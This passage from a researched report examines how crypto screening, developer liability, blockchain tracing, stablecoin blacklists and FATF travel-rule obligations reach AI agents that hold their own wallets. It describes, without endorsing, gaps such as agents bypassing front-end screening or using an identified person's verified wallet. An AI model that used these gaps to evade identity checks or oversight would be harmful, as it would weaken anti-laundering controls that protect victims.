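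Screening of this kind affects people more than software. An agent has little need for a visual interface and can send a transaction straight to the contract, which does no screening. It may still depend on companies that can restrict what it does. Its wallet provider may screen what it signs, as Coinbase does with transfers, and whoever runs the aggregator it uses can refuse to quote it a price. The agent's operator has chosen to accept these checks in return for convenience or safety.

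A check inside the pool is harder to avoid. The latest version of Uniswap, from 2025, lets the creator of a pool add code that runs before every trade. Coinbase uses this for pools that admit only verified users. It identifies a customer in the ordinary way, then records on the blockchain that the customer's address has passed. The added code rejects trades from any address without that record. The issuer of a token can also write a similar rule into the token itself, as some issuers of tokenised investment funds do, so that no pool can deliver it to an unapproved address.

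An agent can still use a verified pool if an identified person lends it a verified wallet, because the blockchain record cannot show who or what is currently using the key.

For ordinary tokens, verified pools also have to compete with open ones, which the constant-product formula makes difficult. If a verified pool has a tenth as much money as an open one, a sale of the same size moves its price far more. Traders who don't need the verification will get a better price in the open pool, and depositors will tend to follow them. Verified pools are likely to appeal mainly to institutions that cannot legally trade with strangers. As long as open pools for the same tokens exist, a program without a verified owner loses little by being kept out of the verified ones.

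### Whether the developers are liable

Authorities can also prosecute the people behind the software. The leading US criminal cases concern mixers, services that obscure the link between the sender and recipient of a crypto payment. These cases also matter for decentralized exchanges because the defendants built software that moved other people's money without identity checks.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, in August 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed the department to block property, and the court reasoned that a smart contract nobody can change or control is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

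The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, continued. Prosecutors alleged that the mixer had enabled the laundering of more than $1 billion. In August 2025 a jury found him guilty of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the other two counts, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, which each carry up to 20 years.

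The Justice Department wanted to retry those two counts in October 2026, but Judge Katherine Polk Failla set the trial for 26 April 2027, according to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*. Storm's lawyers asked her in September 2025 to overturn his existing conviction for lack of evidence. She heard their arguments in April 2026 but has not yet ruled.

The other case ended without a trial. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill founded Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin wallet with a mixing service, which prosecutors said had laundered $100 million in criminal proceeds. In July 2025, both pleaded guilty to conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, but not to money laundering. That November, a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four, and fined each $250,000. Because of the pleas, no jury decided whether the wallet was a money transmitter. FinCEN staff had told prosecutors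 before the indictment that it probably wasn't, since it never held its users' coins.

The developers' defenders argue that publishing code is not running a financial business. Storm could not take his users' money, return it or stop a payment, because nobody could alter the contracts after their launch. If he is guilty because strangers misused his software, the makers of encrypted messaging apps could be guilty too. His lawyers also cite a unanimous Supreme Court ruling from March 2026 about an internet provider whose customers infringed copyright. According to CVJ.CH, the court held that a provider is not liable merely because it knows about the infringement. It must intend the infringement, for instance by encouraging it or tailoring its service to it. However, Failla may not find a copyright case relevant to a criminal charge about moving money.

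Prosecutors reply that the defendants did much more than publish code. Storm and his partners ran the website most people used to access Tornado Cash, and they stood to profit from a token connected with it. They could have restricted the website, whether or not they could restrict the contracts. According to the indictment, they added a sanctions screen in 2022, after North Korean hackers had started using the service, but agreed in private chats that it would not work. The Samourai founders had even more control because they ran the servers their mixing service depended on. They also collected fees for its use.

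The argument about publishing code is therefore much stronger for Tornado Cash's contracts than for its website, and weak for Samourai's servers. A developer who publishes an exchange's code and has no further role would have a better defence than any of these men. A company that runs the exchange's website, takes a fee there and knows that thieves use it is more legally exposed.

US courts have been more sympathetic to exchange developers in civil cases. In 2023 Failla herself dismissed a suit against Uniswap Labs by investors who had bought fraudulent tokens through the exchange. She compared it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. In 2025 an appeals court upheld her dismissal of the federal claims. That August, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime, and that the department would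 not bring new charges of this type over truly decentralized software whose developers have no custody of users' assets. But a later administration can reverse this policy, and the department is still pursuing Storm.

Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that, in a third mixer case, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated Bitcoin Fog. The appeal concerned whether prosecutors had brought the case in the right city and whether the evidence connecting him to the service was reliable. Bitcoin Fog also took possession of its customers' coins, so the ruling offers little guidance on software that never holds them.

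Prosecution does not always stop the software involved. When the authorities seized Samourai's servers in April 2024, its mixing service stopped working. Tornado Cash's contracts kept running through the sanctions, the arrest and the trial because they did not depend on a server that anyone could seize. Uniswap's pools don't depend on one either. If a court shut down Uniswap Labs, people would lose a convenient website, but programs could still swap tokens by sending trades directly to the contracts.

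## How transfers are traced and stablecoins frozen

Anyone can read every trade made through a Uniswap pool, even though no authority can switch the pool off. To find out who controls an address, an investigator starts with this public record and usually finishes by asking a company for a customer's name.

### Grouping and labelling addresses

One person or program can have thousands of addresses, so the investigator first works out which of them belong together, a step analysts call clustering. On Bitcoin, clustering relies on how wallets make payments. A Bitcoin wallet keeps each amount it receives separate, like banknotes of odd values, and has to spend each one whole.

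Suppose a wallet has received 0.3 bitcoin at one address and 0.4 at another, and its owner wants to pay 0.6. The wallet puts both amounts into one transaction and signs for both addresses, so an investigator can infer that one party has both keys and group the addresses. Ignoring the fee, 0.1 bitcoin is left over, and the wallet usually sends this change to a new address of its own. An investigator who can tell the change from the payment can add the new address to the group. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a study of illicit bitcoin flows, counts these two rules for grouping addresses among the most established.

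The computer scientist Sarah Meiklejohn and her colleagues showed in 2013 how much such rules could reveal. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, and noted the addresses each service used. A label on one address applied to its whole cluster, so they could name clusters containing more than 1.8 million addresses. The names were mostly those of services rather than individual users, but police could use them to work out which company to ask.

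The same two rules do not work on Ethereum, because it keeps a running balance for each address. They are also less necessary there, since an agent that pays all its suppliers from one address leaves its whole history in one place. To connect several Ethereum addresses, investigators can check who supplied the first ether for fees, or whether the addresses send money to the same deposit address at an exchange. This also works for a program's address, because the ledger shows where its first funds came from.

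Once the clusters are labelled, investigators follow the money from one to the next. U.Today's *Binance CEO Breaks Silence on $47 Million USDT Freeze* (2025) describes how Chainalysis, the leading tracing company, traced dozens of transfers from victims of investment scams. The money went into a few collecting wallets and then to five addresses, which held about $47 million in USDT, the largest stablecoin. The authorities froze the USDT before the scammers could cash out. If the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, the police can also ask for the customer's record. Privacy coins such as Zcash and mixing services such as Tornado Cash can break the trail or leave investigators with only probable links.

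The ledger is permanent, so investigators can trace stolen funds years after a theft. In 2022, the US Justice Department arrested a couple in Manhattan and seized $3.6 billion of the bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. TweakTown reports that the seizure depended on court-approved searches of online accounts, which gave the government the private keys. Without those keys, it could have tracked the bitcoin but not moved it.

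### How often the grouping is wrong

A wrong link merges two whole groups of addresses, so everything known about one then seems to apply to the other. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some rules merge addresses based on a single transaction, which can join unrelated users until many groups collapse into one. The study uses a neural network to compare how addresses behave across the whole transaction record and to flag suspicious merges. It notes that few others have tried to correct the traditional rules.

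Researchers tested rules for identifying change on transactions whose owners they already knew. The best rule was wrong in 0.02% of the links it made, and the next best in 12.7%. The most accurate rule was designed for one pattern, a long chain of payments that gradually uses up a large sum, so it may not do as well on other patterns.

Combining rules for grouping addresses links more of them but also compounds the rules' mistakes. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) applied two rules to Cardano, a network whose payments work much like Bitcoin's. One grouped addresses that funded the same payment, and the other grouped addresses that shared an identifier for earning rewards. Separately they produced 19.2 million and 18.5 million clusters, and together only 8.8 million. Some of the clusters were implausibly large. The study attributes this to false links, which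 can arise when several people sign one transaction.

*Quality over Quantity* describes a stricter method, KeyLinker, which groups Bitcoin addresses only if they are derived from the same public key in different formats. The match is mathematically certain, so KeyLinker makes no false merges, but it can only connect addresses whose owner has reused a key.

The commercial tools are harder to judge, since outsiders rarely see the data behind them. *Ghost Clusters*, presented in 2025 by Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg of Delft University of Technology, examined Chainalysis's data on a mixing service and two illegal online markets. Police had seized the servers of all three, so the researchers could compare the addresses Chainalysis attributed to each service with the addresses that service actually controlled.

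In *Chainalysis Blockchain Data Proven Highly Accurate by Independent Study* (Moen, 2025), Chainalysis reports that its tool found up to 94.85% of a service's real addresses, with few false positives. At best, then, it missed about one in twenty. Chainalysis tells customers that the study confirms its data to be "the most accurate and reliable", but the study evaluated only Chainalysis, so it cannot show that competitors do worse.

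All three services also had many addresses and customers, so the result is little evidence of how well the tools would group the few addresses of one person or AI agent. Machine learning may not solve this problem soon, because Allen and colleagues find that it works best for analysing crypto in controlled settings with plenty of training data. Clustering is good evidence of where to look next but much weaker evidence that a particular person made a particular payment.

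### Estimates of illicit money

Analytics firms also use their labels to calculate the headline figures for crypto crime. They add up the value that reached addresses they have labelled as illicit, such as those of scammers, thieves and sanctioned companies. A firm's total therefore rises whenever it finds more illicit addresses, even if crime stays the same. The total also leaves out much criminal money that looks like ordinary business on the ledger, such as a drug dealer's savings at an exchange.

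CoinGeek's *Did Tether freeze Venezuela's stablecoins?* reports that TRM Labs, another of these firms, put illicit volume at a record $158 billion for 2025, up from $64 billion in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable because TRM changed its method, which it thought had undercounted before. TRM also said the illicit share of all activity fell from 1.3% to 1.2%.

These numbers are consistent only if total activity grew from about $4.9 trillion to $13.2 trillion in a year. Crypto use may have grown that fast, but TRM may also have started counting more of it. The share depends on what TRM counts, since including a trading bot that moves the same money back and forth raises the total and makes crime look rarer.

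TRM and its competitors sell tracing software to police forces and crypto companies. Reporting a large total for crime helps persuade police that they need the software, and the companies and their customers are reassured if that total is a small share of all crypto activity. These commercial interests don't make the figures wrong, but $158 billion is better read as the amount one firm had identified by early 2026 than as a measurement of crime.

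### The blacklist in the token contract

An investigator who finds stolen bitcoin at an address can only watch it unless someone hands over the key or the thief sends it to a company. If the address holds USDT or USDC, the investigator can ask the company that issued the tokens to freeze them.

Tether and Circle both wrote the power to freeze tokens into their contracts. On Ethereum, the USDT contract has a function called `addBlackList`, which only the contract's owner, Tether, can call. The equivalent in USDC is `blacklist`, which only an address appointed by Circle can call. Each function adds an address to a list, and the contract then rejects any attempt to send tokens from that address, even if the transaction has a valid signature. The issuer doesn't need the address's private key to do this.

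An address on Tether's list can no longer send USDT, though it can still receive it. Circle's list blocks both sending and receiving, according to F-NEWS's German report *Nach dem Binance-Hack*. A freeze covers only the issuer's own token, so an agent with frozen USDC could still spend the ether at the same address.

Stablecoin freezes are visible on the public ledger. In *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026), EconoTimes used only the ledger to reconstruct one freeze, including the minute on 9 November when Tether added all five addresses to its blocklist.

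A bank can freeze only the accounts it holds, but it can find a customer's accounts by name. A stablecoin issuer can block its token at any address without knowing who controls the address. If the same person has other addresses, and there may be a hundred of them, the issuer has to find each one.

The legal threshold for a freeze can also be lower. Tether will act on one verified request from any of more than 275 law enforcement agencies, without a court order, according to the blockchain security company BlockSec. It blocks addresses under US sanctions without waiting for a request. Several Tether officials must approve each freeze, which protects against a rogue employee. Circle reserves the right in its terms of use to freeze USDC at "Blocked Addresses", and a 2025 US law requires stablecoin issuers to be able to block tokens. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026),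 a study of emergency powers in crypto, finds that giving issuers this power allows a quick response but leaves a lot to their discretion.

Some issuers can also take the tokens away. Tether can destroy the balance at a blocked address and issue the same amount to a victim or the police. EMM Legal, a law firm that helps clients contest freezes, calculated in its guide *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* that Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025. The firm also found that only 3.6% of the addresses Tether had ever blocked were later unblocked.

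### How much issuers freeze, and how quickly

In 2025, Tether blocked more than 4,100 addresses on Ethereum and Tron holding about $1.26 billion in USDT, according to BlockSec. The pace has since increased. EMM Legal's mid-2026 guide gives 4,858 addresses and over $2.24 billion for the previous twelve months.

The largest freezes have grown quickly. In January 2026 Tether blocked $182 million that *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* links to Venezuela's state oil company. In April it blocked $344 million at two addresses in coordination with OFAC, the US sanctions office, bringing the total it had frozen to $4.4 billion, according to FXStreet (2026). By 31 October the total had passed 7 billion USDT, according to Tether figures reported in The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). Tether says it has returned about 1.2 billion of this to victims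 and law enforcement.

Circle has frozen less. *StableAML* (2026), a study of money laundering with stablecoins, cites 2025 research that put the total amount of USDC frozen at more than $1 billion. Circle then froze about $1.1 billion after a single theft.

In that theft, on 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that Ari Redbord, TRM's head of policy, said Tether and Circle responded in roughly the first hour. Tether and TRM both have reasons to present freezes as fast, since Tether wants to show that USDT is a bad choice for criminals and TRM runs a joint crime unit with Tether.

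The amount that escaped freezing is a better test. *Binance'ten çalınan kriptolarda yeni ayrıntı*, a Turkish news report, summarises findings from the analytics firm Elliptic. Circle froze all 823 million of the stolen USDC, but the thieves had already swapped about $786 million of stablecoins into other assets. Elliptic put stablecoins at 54% of the haul, so more than a fifth of the stolen stablecoins escaped in those early swaps.

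This was also close to the best case for speed, because Binance had strong reasons to alert the issuers immediately and they had strong reasons to act quickly. Someone who steals $5,000 from an AI agent's wallet at three in the morning will probably have much longer to move the money, because the operator has to notice the theft and then persuade the police or the issuer to act.

### Choosing between stablecoins and ether

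Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can blacklist addresses, but their prices can drop sharply. An agent's operator therefore has to weigh the risk of a stablecoin being frozen against the risk of a fall in price.

*Stablecoin Runs as Safe-Asset Stress Signals* (2026) found that USDT stayed within about one cent of a dollar throughout the period it examined. In March 2023, Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell to 87 cents before it recovered. In the study's regular price series, USDC's worst deviation was less than two cents, presumably because the fall lasted only a weekend. An agent that had to pay a bill in USDC that weekend would still have faced the larger drop.

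Ether's price changes much more in an ordinary month. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) values frozen coins using an ether price of $2,217 from around the end of October 2026. On 25 November, the price shown on the page for *Tether sought 20% fees to return frozen USDT, Bloomberg says* (CoinLab, 2026) was $1,653. An agent that set aside $1,000 in ether for server bills at the October price would have had about $746 left less than four weeks later, without spending anything.

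For most agents, price risk is far greater than the risk of a freeze. Tether blocks a few thousand addresses a year, out of many millions that hold its token. But Daodu points out that issuers can block innocent people whose address received tainted money in a trade. An agent that sells its services to strangers is exposed to this risk because it has little idea where their money comes from and cannot refuse an incoming payment.

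Recovering frozen stablecoins can be slow and expensive. CoinLab relays a Bloomberg report about Bittok, which lost $50 million in a 2020 hack. A Tether lawyer mentioned a 20% fee for reissuing Bittok's frozen USDT to the company that had since bought Bittok. Claimants also have to identify themselves and show a right to the money. An agent with no known owner cannot do this, so an issuer freeze can reimpose the identity requirement that the agent avoided when it opened its account.

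Ether can sometimes be frozen too. Many networks built on top of Ethereum have a small council that can make emergency changes. After the Binance theft, the council of one such network, Arbitrum, froze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million. A council can act only on its own network, so it cannot freeze ether on Ethereum itself.

### What happened to the money from Bybit

The theft from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 was the largest in crypto's history until the one at Binance. The thieves, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, took about $1.5 billion. Nearly all of it was in ether, which no issuer could block, and closely related tokens.

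Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported what had happened to the roughly $1.4 billion stolen, according to MPost's *Bybit Reports Majority Of $1.4B In Stolen Funds Remain Traceable* (2025). Investigators could still trace 68.57% of the money, or about $960 million. They had lost track of 27.59%, about $386 million, mostly after it went through mixing services. Exchanges and others had frozen 3.84%, about $54 million. Zhou gave no figure for money returned to Bybit.

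Investigators could therefore see most of the money but do almost nothing about it. The thieves had converted much of the ether into about 10,000 bitcoin, spread over 35,772 wallets, and nobody could freeze the bitcoin either. Because the ledger is public, amateurs could join the investigation, and Bybit offered rewards for useful information. It accepted 70 of the 5,443 reports it received.

The Binance theft turned out differently because much of the stolen cryptocurrency was in stablecoins. Elliptic's figures appear in Voice of America's Ukrainian-language report *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти* and in UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*.

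| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | About $1.5 billion | About $6.4 billion |
| Share in stablecoins | Almost none | 54% |
| Frozen or seized | 3.84% after two months | 44% within days |
| Visible but not frozen | 68.57% after two months | About $2.35 billion after three weeks |
| Returned to the exchange | No figure in Zhou's account | $27.8 million after five weeks |

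For Binance, subtracting the frozen and visible amounts leaves about $1.2 billion unexplained. Part of that gap reflects the fall in the value of bitcoin and ether in the meantime, so not all of it can be counted as laundered.

The figure in the last row of the table is small because freezing money does not return it. Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi, but the order binds only exchanges and has no effect on wallets the thieves control. The US Justice Department got court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). Normally, the government would then file a forfeiture claim, and a judge would decide who is entitled to the money.

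Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* that BitGo, which issues the stablecoin USD1, used the token contract to move $27.8 million from a hackers' wallet to Binance without the holder's consent. This first repayment was less than half of one percent of what the thieves had taken.

Court action also works for ordinary victims, but on a smaller scale. The Justice Department's *United States uses civil asset forfeiture to recover nearly $1.7M for victims* describes how prosecutors in Virginia had to win title to the stablecoins from an investment scam before they could start returning them to the victim.

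### The people who turn crypto into cash

After a theft, software makes many of the transfers. By 20 November Elliptic had followed the stolen Binance money through more than 27,000 wallets and about 90,000 transactions. In the early days the thieves opened a new wallet roughly every 30 seconds and made a transaction every 10. Elliptic thought they were probably using ordinary scripts, not AI agents as some observers suspected, because payments came at regular intervals, amounts repeated, and the software retried failed transactions in exactly the same way. "Nothing we have seen shows an AI agent making decisions," the firm wrote, as quoted in The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026).

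Despite this speed, Elliptic estimated in early November that the thieves had cashed out only a "negligible amount". Two weeks later it still saw little evidence of cashing out. The Bybit thieves had similarly converted their 499,000 ether in ten days but taken months to turn the proceeds into ordinary money.

Laundering is slowest at the stage that requires other people. According to Zhou, the Bybit money ended up with over-the-counter brokers, who arrange large trades privately, and on sites where individuals trade directly with one another. Elliptic expects the Binance thieves to use brokers and Chinese money laundering networks. Its founder, Tom Robinson, noticed that the stolen funds were increasingly being moved during certain hours of the day. Because a script can run at any hour, he suspects that the hackers may be handing the money to human launderers, although he doesn't consider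 the timing conclusive.

These networks can be large businesses. The US Treasury barred American banks from dealing with Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and called it "a critical node" for laundering the proceeds of North Korean thefts, according to CoinGeek's *Crypto’s role in pig butchering scams laid bare in new ICIJ report*. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists traced at least $408 million from Huione to accounts at Binance in the year to July 2025. CryptoPotato's *How Criminal Millions Sprinted Through Binance, OKX, and Other Top Crypto Exchanges* reports that the same investigation found cash desks and couriers in several large cities that pay out large sums for crypto without asking for a name. More than a dozen former compliance employees of exchanges told the reporters they had struggled to keep up.

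North Korea's hackers have state backing and years of dealings with such brokers. A program that stole or earned the same coins could move them just as fast, but it would still have to find people willing to exchange them for cash and trust those people to pay.

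## Entering and leaving the regulated money system

Governments regulate cryptocurrency mainly through the companies that handle it. They can't make Ethereum check identities, but they can require a company that sells ether for dollars to identify its buyers. An AI agent can therefore hold, swap and send tokens without an identity check, but face one the first time someone wants to turn those tokens into money in a bank account.

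### Users, exchangers and administrators

The United States adopted this approach early. FinCEN (2013) divided the people who deal in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services. An exchanger, as a business, exchanges it for ordinary money or other virtual currency. An administrator issues it as a business and has the authority to redeem it, which takes it out of circulation.

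An exchanger or administrator is normally a money transmitter, the same legal category as a company that wires money abroad. It must register with FinCEN, keep records and report suspicious activity. A user has none of these duties. The classification depends on what someone does with the currency, so it applies to bitcoin, which has no issuer, as well as to tokens issued by a company.

In a later ruling, FinCEN (2014) described a user as someone who buys things "on the user's own behalf". A shop owner who lets an AI agent spend USDC on product photographs for the shop is therefore a user. But if the agent takes USDC from strangers and forwards it to their suppliers for a fee, someone is transmitting money as a business, and FinCEN would look for the person who runs the agent.

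FinCEN considered a similar case in its 2019 guidance on decentralized applications, which are programs that run on a blockchain. When such a program accepts and transmits value, FinCEN may treat the program, its owners or operators, or both as the money transmitter. Software cannot register with an agency or pay a fine, so in practice the duties would fall on a person or company, if FinCEN could identify one.

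The international standard makes much the same distinction. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that the standard generally places duties on intermediaries, not individuals. A company that makes hardware wallets or self-custody software is outside the rules unless it also exchanges or transfers crypto for customers. The main exception is sanctions law, which can also apply to a private person who pays from their own wallet. The prosecutions of mixer developers depended on the same distinction, between publishing software and moving other people's money.

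### What an on-ramp or off-ramp has to do

Suppose Ana, who lives in the US, buys $2,000 in USDC from an exchange for an agent she is building. The exchange has to establish who she is. US law requires it, as a money transmitter, to have a written programme with procedures for verifying customers, but does not prescribe the full list of details that a bank must collect. A large exchange will still ask Ana for much the same information as a bank would, and often for a photograph of her face.

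The exchange also checks Ana's name against sanctions lists, and it may check the wallet she wants to use against a tracing company's data. It then has to keep monitoring her transactions. If she said she earns $40,000 a year but moves $300,000 in a month, it should ask where the money comes from. A US money transmitter must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more to FinCEN, usually within 30 days of noticing them, and must not tell the customer about the report.

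Off-ramps do the same in the other direction. FATF describes a French case in which a crypto service provider (a "virtual asset service provider", or VASP, in FATF's terms) noticed a customer receiving money from online casinos. The customer quickly converted it into stablecoins, then into ordinary money in several bank accounts. The gambling did not fit what the provider knew about the customer, and the conversions had no obvious economic purpose, so the provider filed a report with France's financial intelligence unit.

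An agent's legitimate earnings might also look strange to an off-ramp. A program that sells weather data could receive thousands of tiny payments from unknown addresses at all hours. If Ana cashes out this income through her account, the exchange may ask her to explain it, and she will need records that show how the program earned it. The dollars then go to a bank account, and the bank applies its own checks.

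Penalties for ignoring these duties can be heavy. In 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to US charges that included failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. According to FinCEN, it had failed to report well over 100,000 suspicious transactions.

### How the travel rule works

These checks give an exchange information about its own customer. The travel rule requires it to share some of that information with the firm on the other side of a transfer. FATF (2026) summarises the rule in its July update on crypto regulation as requiring firms to obtain, hold and transmit information on both the sender and the recipient, "immediately and securely".

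Suppose Ana now sends $5,000 in USDC from her exchange to Ben, who has an account at another exchange. Under the FATF standard, her exchange has to hold her name, the account number or wallet address she is paying from, and one more detail, such as her street address, national identity number, or date and place of birth. It also needs Ben's name and his account number or wallet address.

Ana's exchange has already verified her details, but it has to ask her for Ben's. It must then find out which company, if any, manages Ben's address, because the address doesn't show this. FATF also expects the exchange to consider whether it can trust that company with the data.

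Ana's exchange sends the names through a private messaging system, while the USDC moves on the public blockchain. Ben's exchange compares the name it receives with its own record of Ben, checks Ana against sanctions lists, and looks for missing details. It cannot stop the tokens from arriving, but it can delay adding them to Ben's balance or send them back.

The amount at which these duties begin varies. FATF lets countries set a threshold of $1,000 or €1,000. Below it, firms should still exchange names and wallet addresses, but need not verify them unless something looks suspicious. US regulators set their $3,000 threshold in the 1990s, when they wrote the rule for banks and money transmitters. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed in 2020 to lower it to $250 for international transfers, but did not adopt the change at the time. The EU's Transfer of Funds Regulation, which has applied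 to crypto since 30 December 2024, has no minimum.

If Ana withdraws the USDC to a self-custodied wallet, there is no second firm to receive the data. FATF still wants the exchange to collect information on the sender and recipient, which the exchange can get only by asking Ana. EU law requires firms to collect this information for every such transfer. Above €1,000, an EU firm must also assess whether its customer owns or controls the wallet. European Banking Authority guidelines suggest ways to show this, such as signing a message with the wallet's key or sending the firm a small amount it specifies.

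These tests show that the customer can use the key on that day, but they cannot rule out that someone else has a copy or that the customer will later let a program use it.

If the wallet belongs to someone else, an EU firm has to take further steps based on the risk, which may include verifying who that person is. Other countries are stricter. According to FATF, Singapore expects its providers to take measures such as limiting these transfers to customers' own wallets, and some regulators ban platforms from allowing any transfers to self-custodied wallets.

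The US has no comparable federal test of who controls the wallet. In December 2020 FinCEN proposed that banks and money transmitters keep records of customers' transactions above $3,000 with self-custodied wallets, including the other party's name and physical address, and report those above $10,000. The proposal attracted thousands of comments, many of them hostile, and stalled.

| | Firm to firm | Firm to self-custodied wallet | Wallet to wallet, no firm |
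|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Both firms | The firm | Nobody, apart from sanctions law |
| Who receives the identifying data | The other firm | Nobody, though the firm keeps what it collects | Nobody |
| FATF standard | Full data above $1,000 or €1,000, and unverified names and addresses below | The firm collects the data from its customer, and countries should address the risk | No travel rule duty |
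| US law | Identifying data from $3,000 | The firm's ordinary duties to its own customer, with no general test of who controls the wallet | No travel rule duty |
| EU law | Full data for any amount | Data for any amount, and a test of who controls the wallet above €1,000 | Outside the regulation |

The right-hand column covers most of what an agent with its own key would do. If the agent pays another program directly, neither side has to collect the other's name, and nobody has a duty to report the payment, even if it looks suspicious. FATF calls this a structural limitation of the present system. The entries in that column are the same whether a payment between two private wallets is for a thousand dollars or a million.

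### How many countries apply the rules

The travel rule works properly only if firms at both ends follow it. An exchange cannot pass Ana's details to a company that has no system for receiving them, and it receives no details about a sender whose exchange never collected them.

In 2026, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered FATF's travel rule question had put the rule into law, and another 11 said they were working on it. The share with the rule rose from 73% in 2025 to 83%, partly because fewer jurisdictions answered. The number with the rule grew from 85 to 91, while the number answering fell from 117 to 109.

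Enforcement is much less common. Of the 91 jurisdictions with the rule, 55 had never issued a finding or directive on it or taken any other supervisory action. That is 60%, though the report's summary calls it "almost half". FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new to have produced cases, and that some supervisors may be helping firms fix problems before punishing them.

All of these answers came from governments describing themselves. In FATF's formal assessments, outside reviewers examined countries' laws and found that only 43 of 149 jurisdictions met or mostly met the requirement on preventive measures, which includes the travel rule. The two results are not directly comparable, since that requirement covers more than the travel rule and some assessments are several years old. But a country can evidently have the rule in law and still fall well short of the standard.

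Counting countries also understates the rule's coverage of the average transfer. FATF members and the other large crypto markets account for about 97% of the global market, and most of them report having the rule, so a customer of a big exchange is much more likely to encounter it than the count suggests.

Firms that serve customers in one country from another with little supervision are the weak point. FATF calls them offshore providers, and says some win business by asking customers for less information and charging lower prices, which they can do because their compliance costs are lower. Its standard only requires a country to license firms that are incorporated or located there. Of 114 jurisdictions with licensing rules, 39 also require a licence from certain firms abroad. Supervisors have responded to firms that ignore them with public warnings, removal from app stores, restrictions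 on access to local banks, and criminal charges.

Governments have made less progress with decentralized exchanges and similar services. FATF's rules apply only to services that somebody controls, which can include ones whose owners call them decentralized. Of 142 jurisdictions, 132 had not identified any decentralized service on their territory that qualified for regulation. Four had imposed licensing requirements, and two had licensed or registered a service. Decentralized services held about $86.6 billion in May 2026, nearly twice as much as three years earlier, according to DefiLlama figures that FATF (2026) cited when announcing a separate report on them.

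PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* reports that FATF wants regulators to concentrate on nearby "choke points" where nobody controls a service. These include companies that issue stablecoins, exchange them for ordinary money, or run the websites people trade through. This is probably the only practical approach, but it reaches an agent only if the agent, or someone acting for it, uses one of those companies.

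Nobody knows how much money moves between self-custodied wallets without passing through a firm. FATF once tried to measure it but gave up on a definitive figure because data companies' estimates differed so widely. In 2026, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated these transfers considered them high risk, but only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collected figures on them. The ratings may be correct, but most governments are making them without knowing how much money the transfers move.

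FATF's July update treats AI mainly as a tool for criminals. It describes thieves who used fake profiles and deepfake video interviews to gain victims' trust, then stole more than $1 million, mostly in stablecoins, and it warns that AI agents can help attackers find flaws in smart contracts. It does not discuss an agent that holds a wallet and pays its own bills. FATF presumably needs no separate category for such an agent, because under existing rules its operator is either a private user or a provider with duties. That works only if somebody can identify the operator. Wu cites a warning from the tracing company TRM Labs that autonomous agents can also split responsibility among several countries.

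### The EU's ban on anonymous accounts

A new EU regulation against money laundering will apply from 10 July 2027. It will prohibit banks and crypto service providers from keeping anonymous accounts, as well as accounts that let customers hide transactions, in particular by using "anonymity-enhancing coins". The best known of these coins is Monero, which conceals the sender, recipient and amount by default.

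The regulation stops companies from offering accounts for privacy coins such as Monero, but people may still hold the coins in self-custodied wallets, so it is narrower than the ban on privacy coins that some headlines have described. According to its preamble, the prohibition does not cover companies that supply wallet hardware or software, as long as they have no access to the wallet or control over it. Several large exchanges had already stopped offering Monero to European customers by the end of 2024, so the prohibition will change little for many people.

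The regulation also requires crypto service providers to identify and verify even one-off customers who exchange less than €1,000. For exchanges of €1,000 or more, they must carry out fuller checks, such as finding out what the transaction is for.

The exemption for wallet suppliers might not cover the companies that sell agent wallets. Coinbase, Circle and MetaMask say that the user keeps custody, but their servers take part in signing, and a regulator would have to decide whether that amounts to "control". If it does, letting people open a wallet with only an email address would be hard to defend in the EU. The decision would not affect an agent whose operator generates the key on a private machine.

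The EU ban on anonymous accounts will restrict where people can buy and sell certain coins, and perhaps how companies sell wallets. Programs will still be able to create self-custodied addresses, because these are not accounts at any company.

### Who has to identify the holder of a stablecoin

Unlike bitcoin, each large stablecoin is issued by a company, but that company has a direct relationship with only a few of the people who hold its tokens. This may limit how much easier stablecoins are to regulate.

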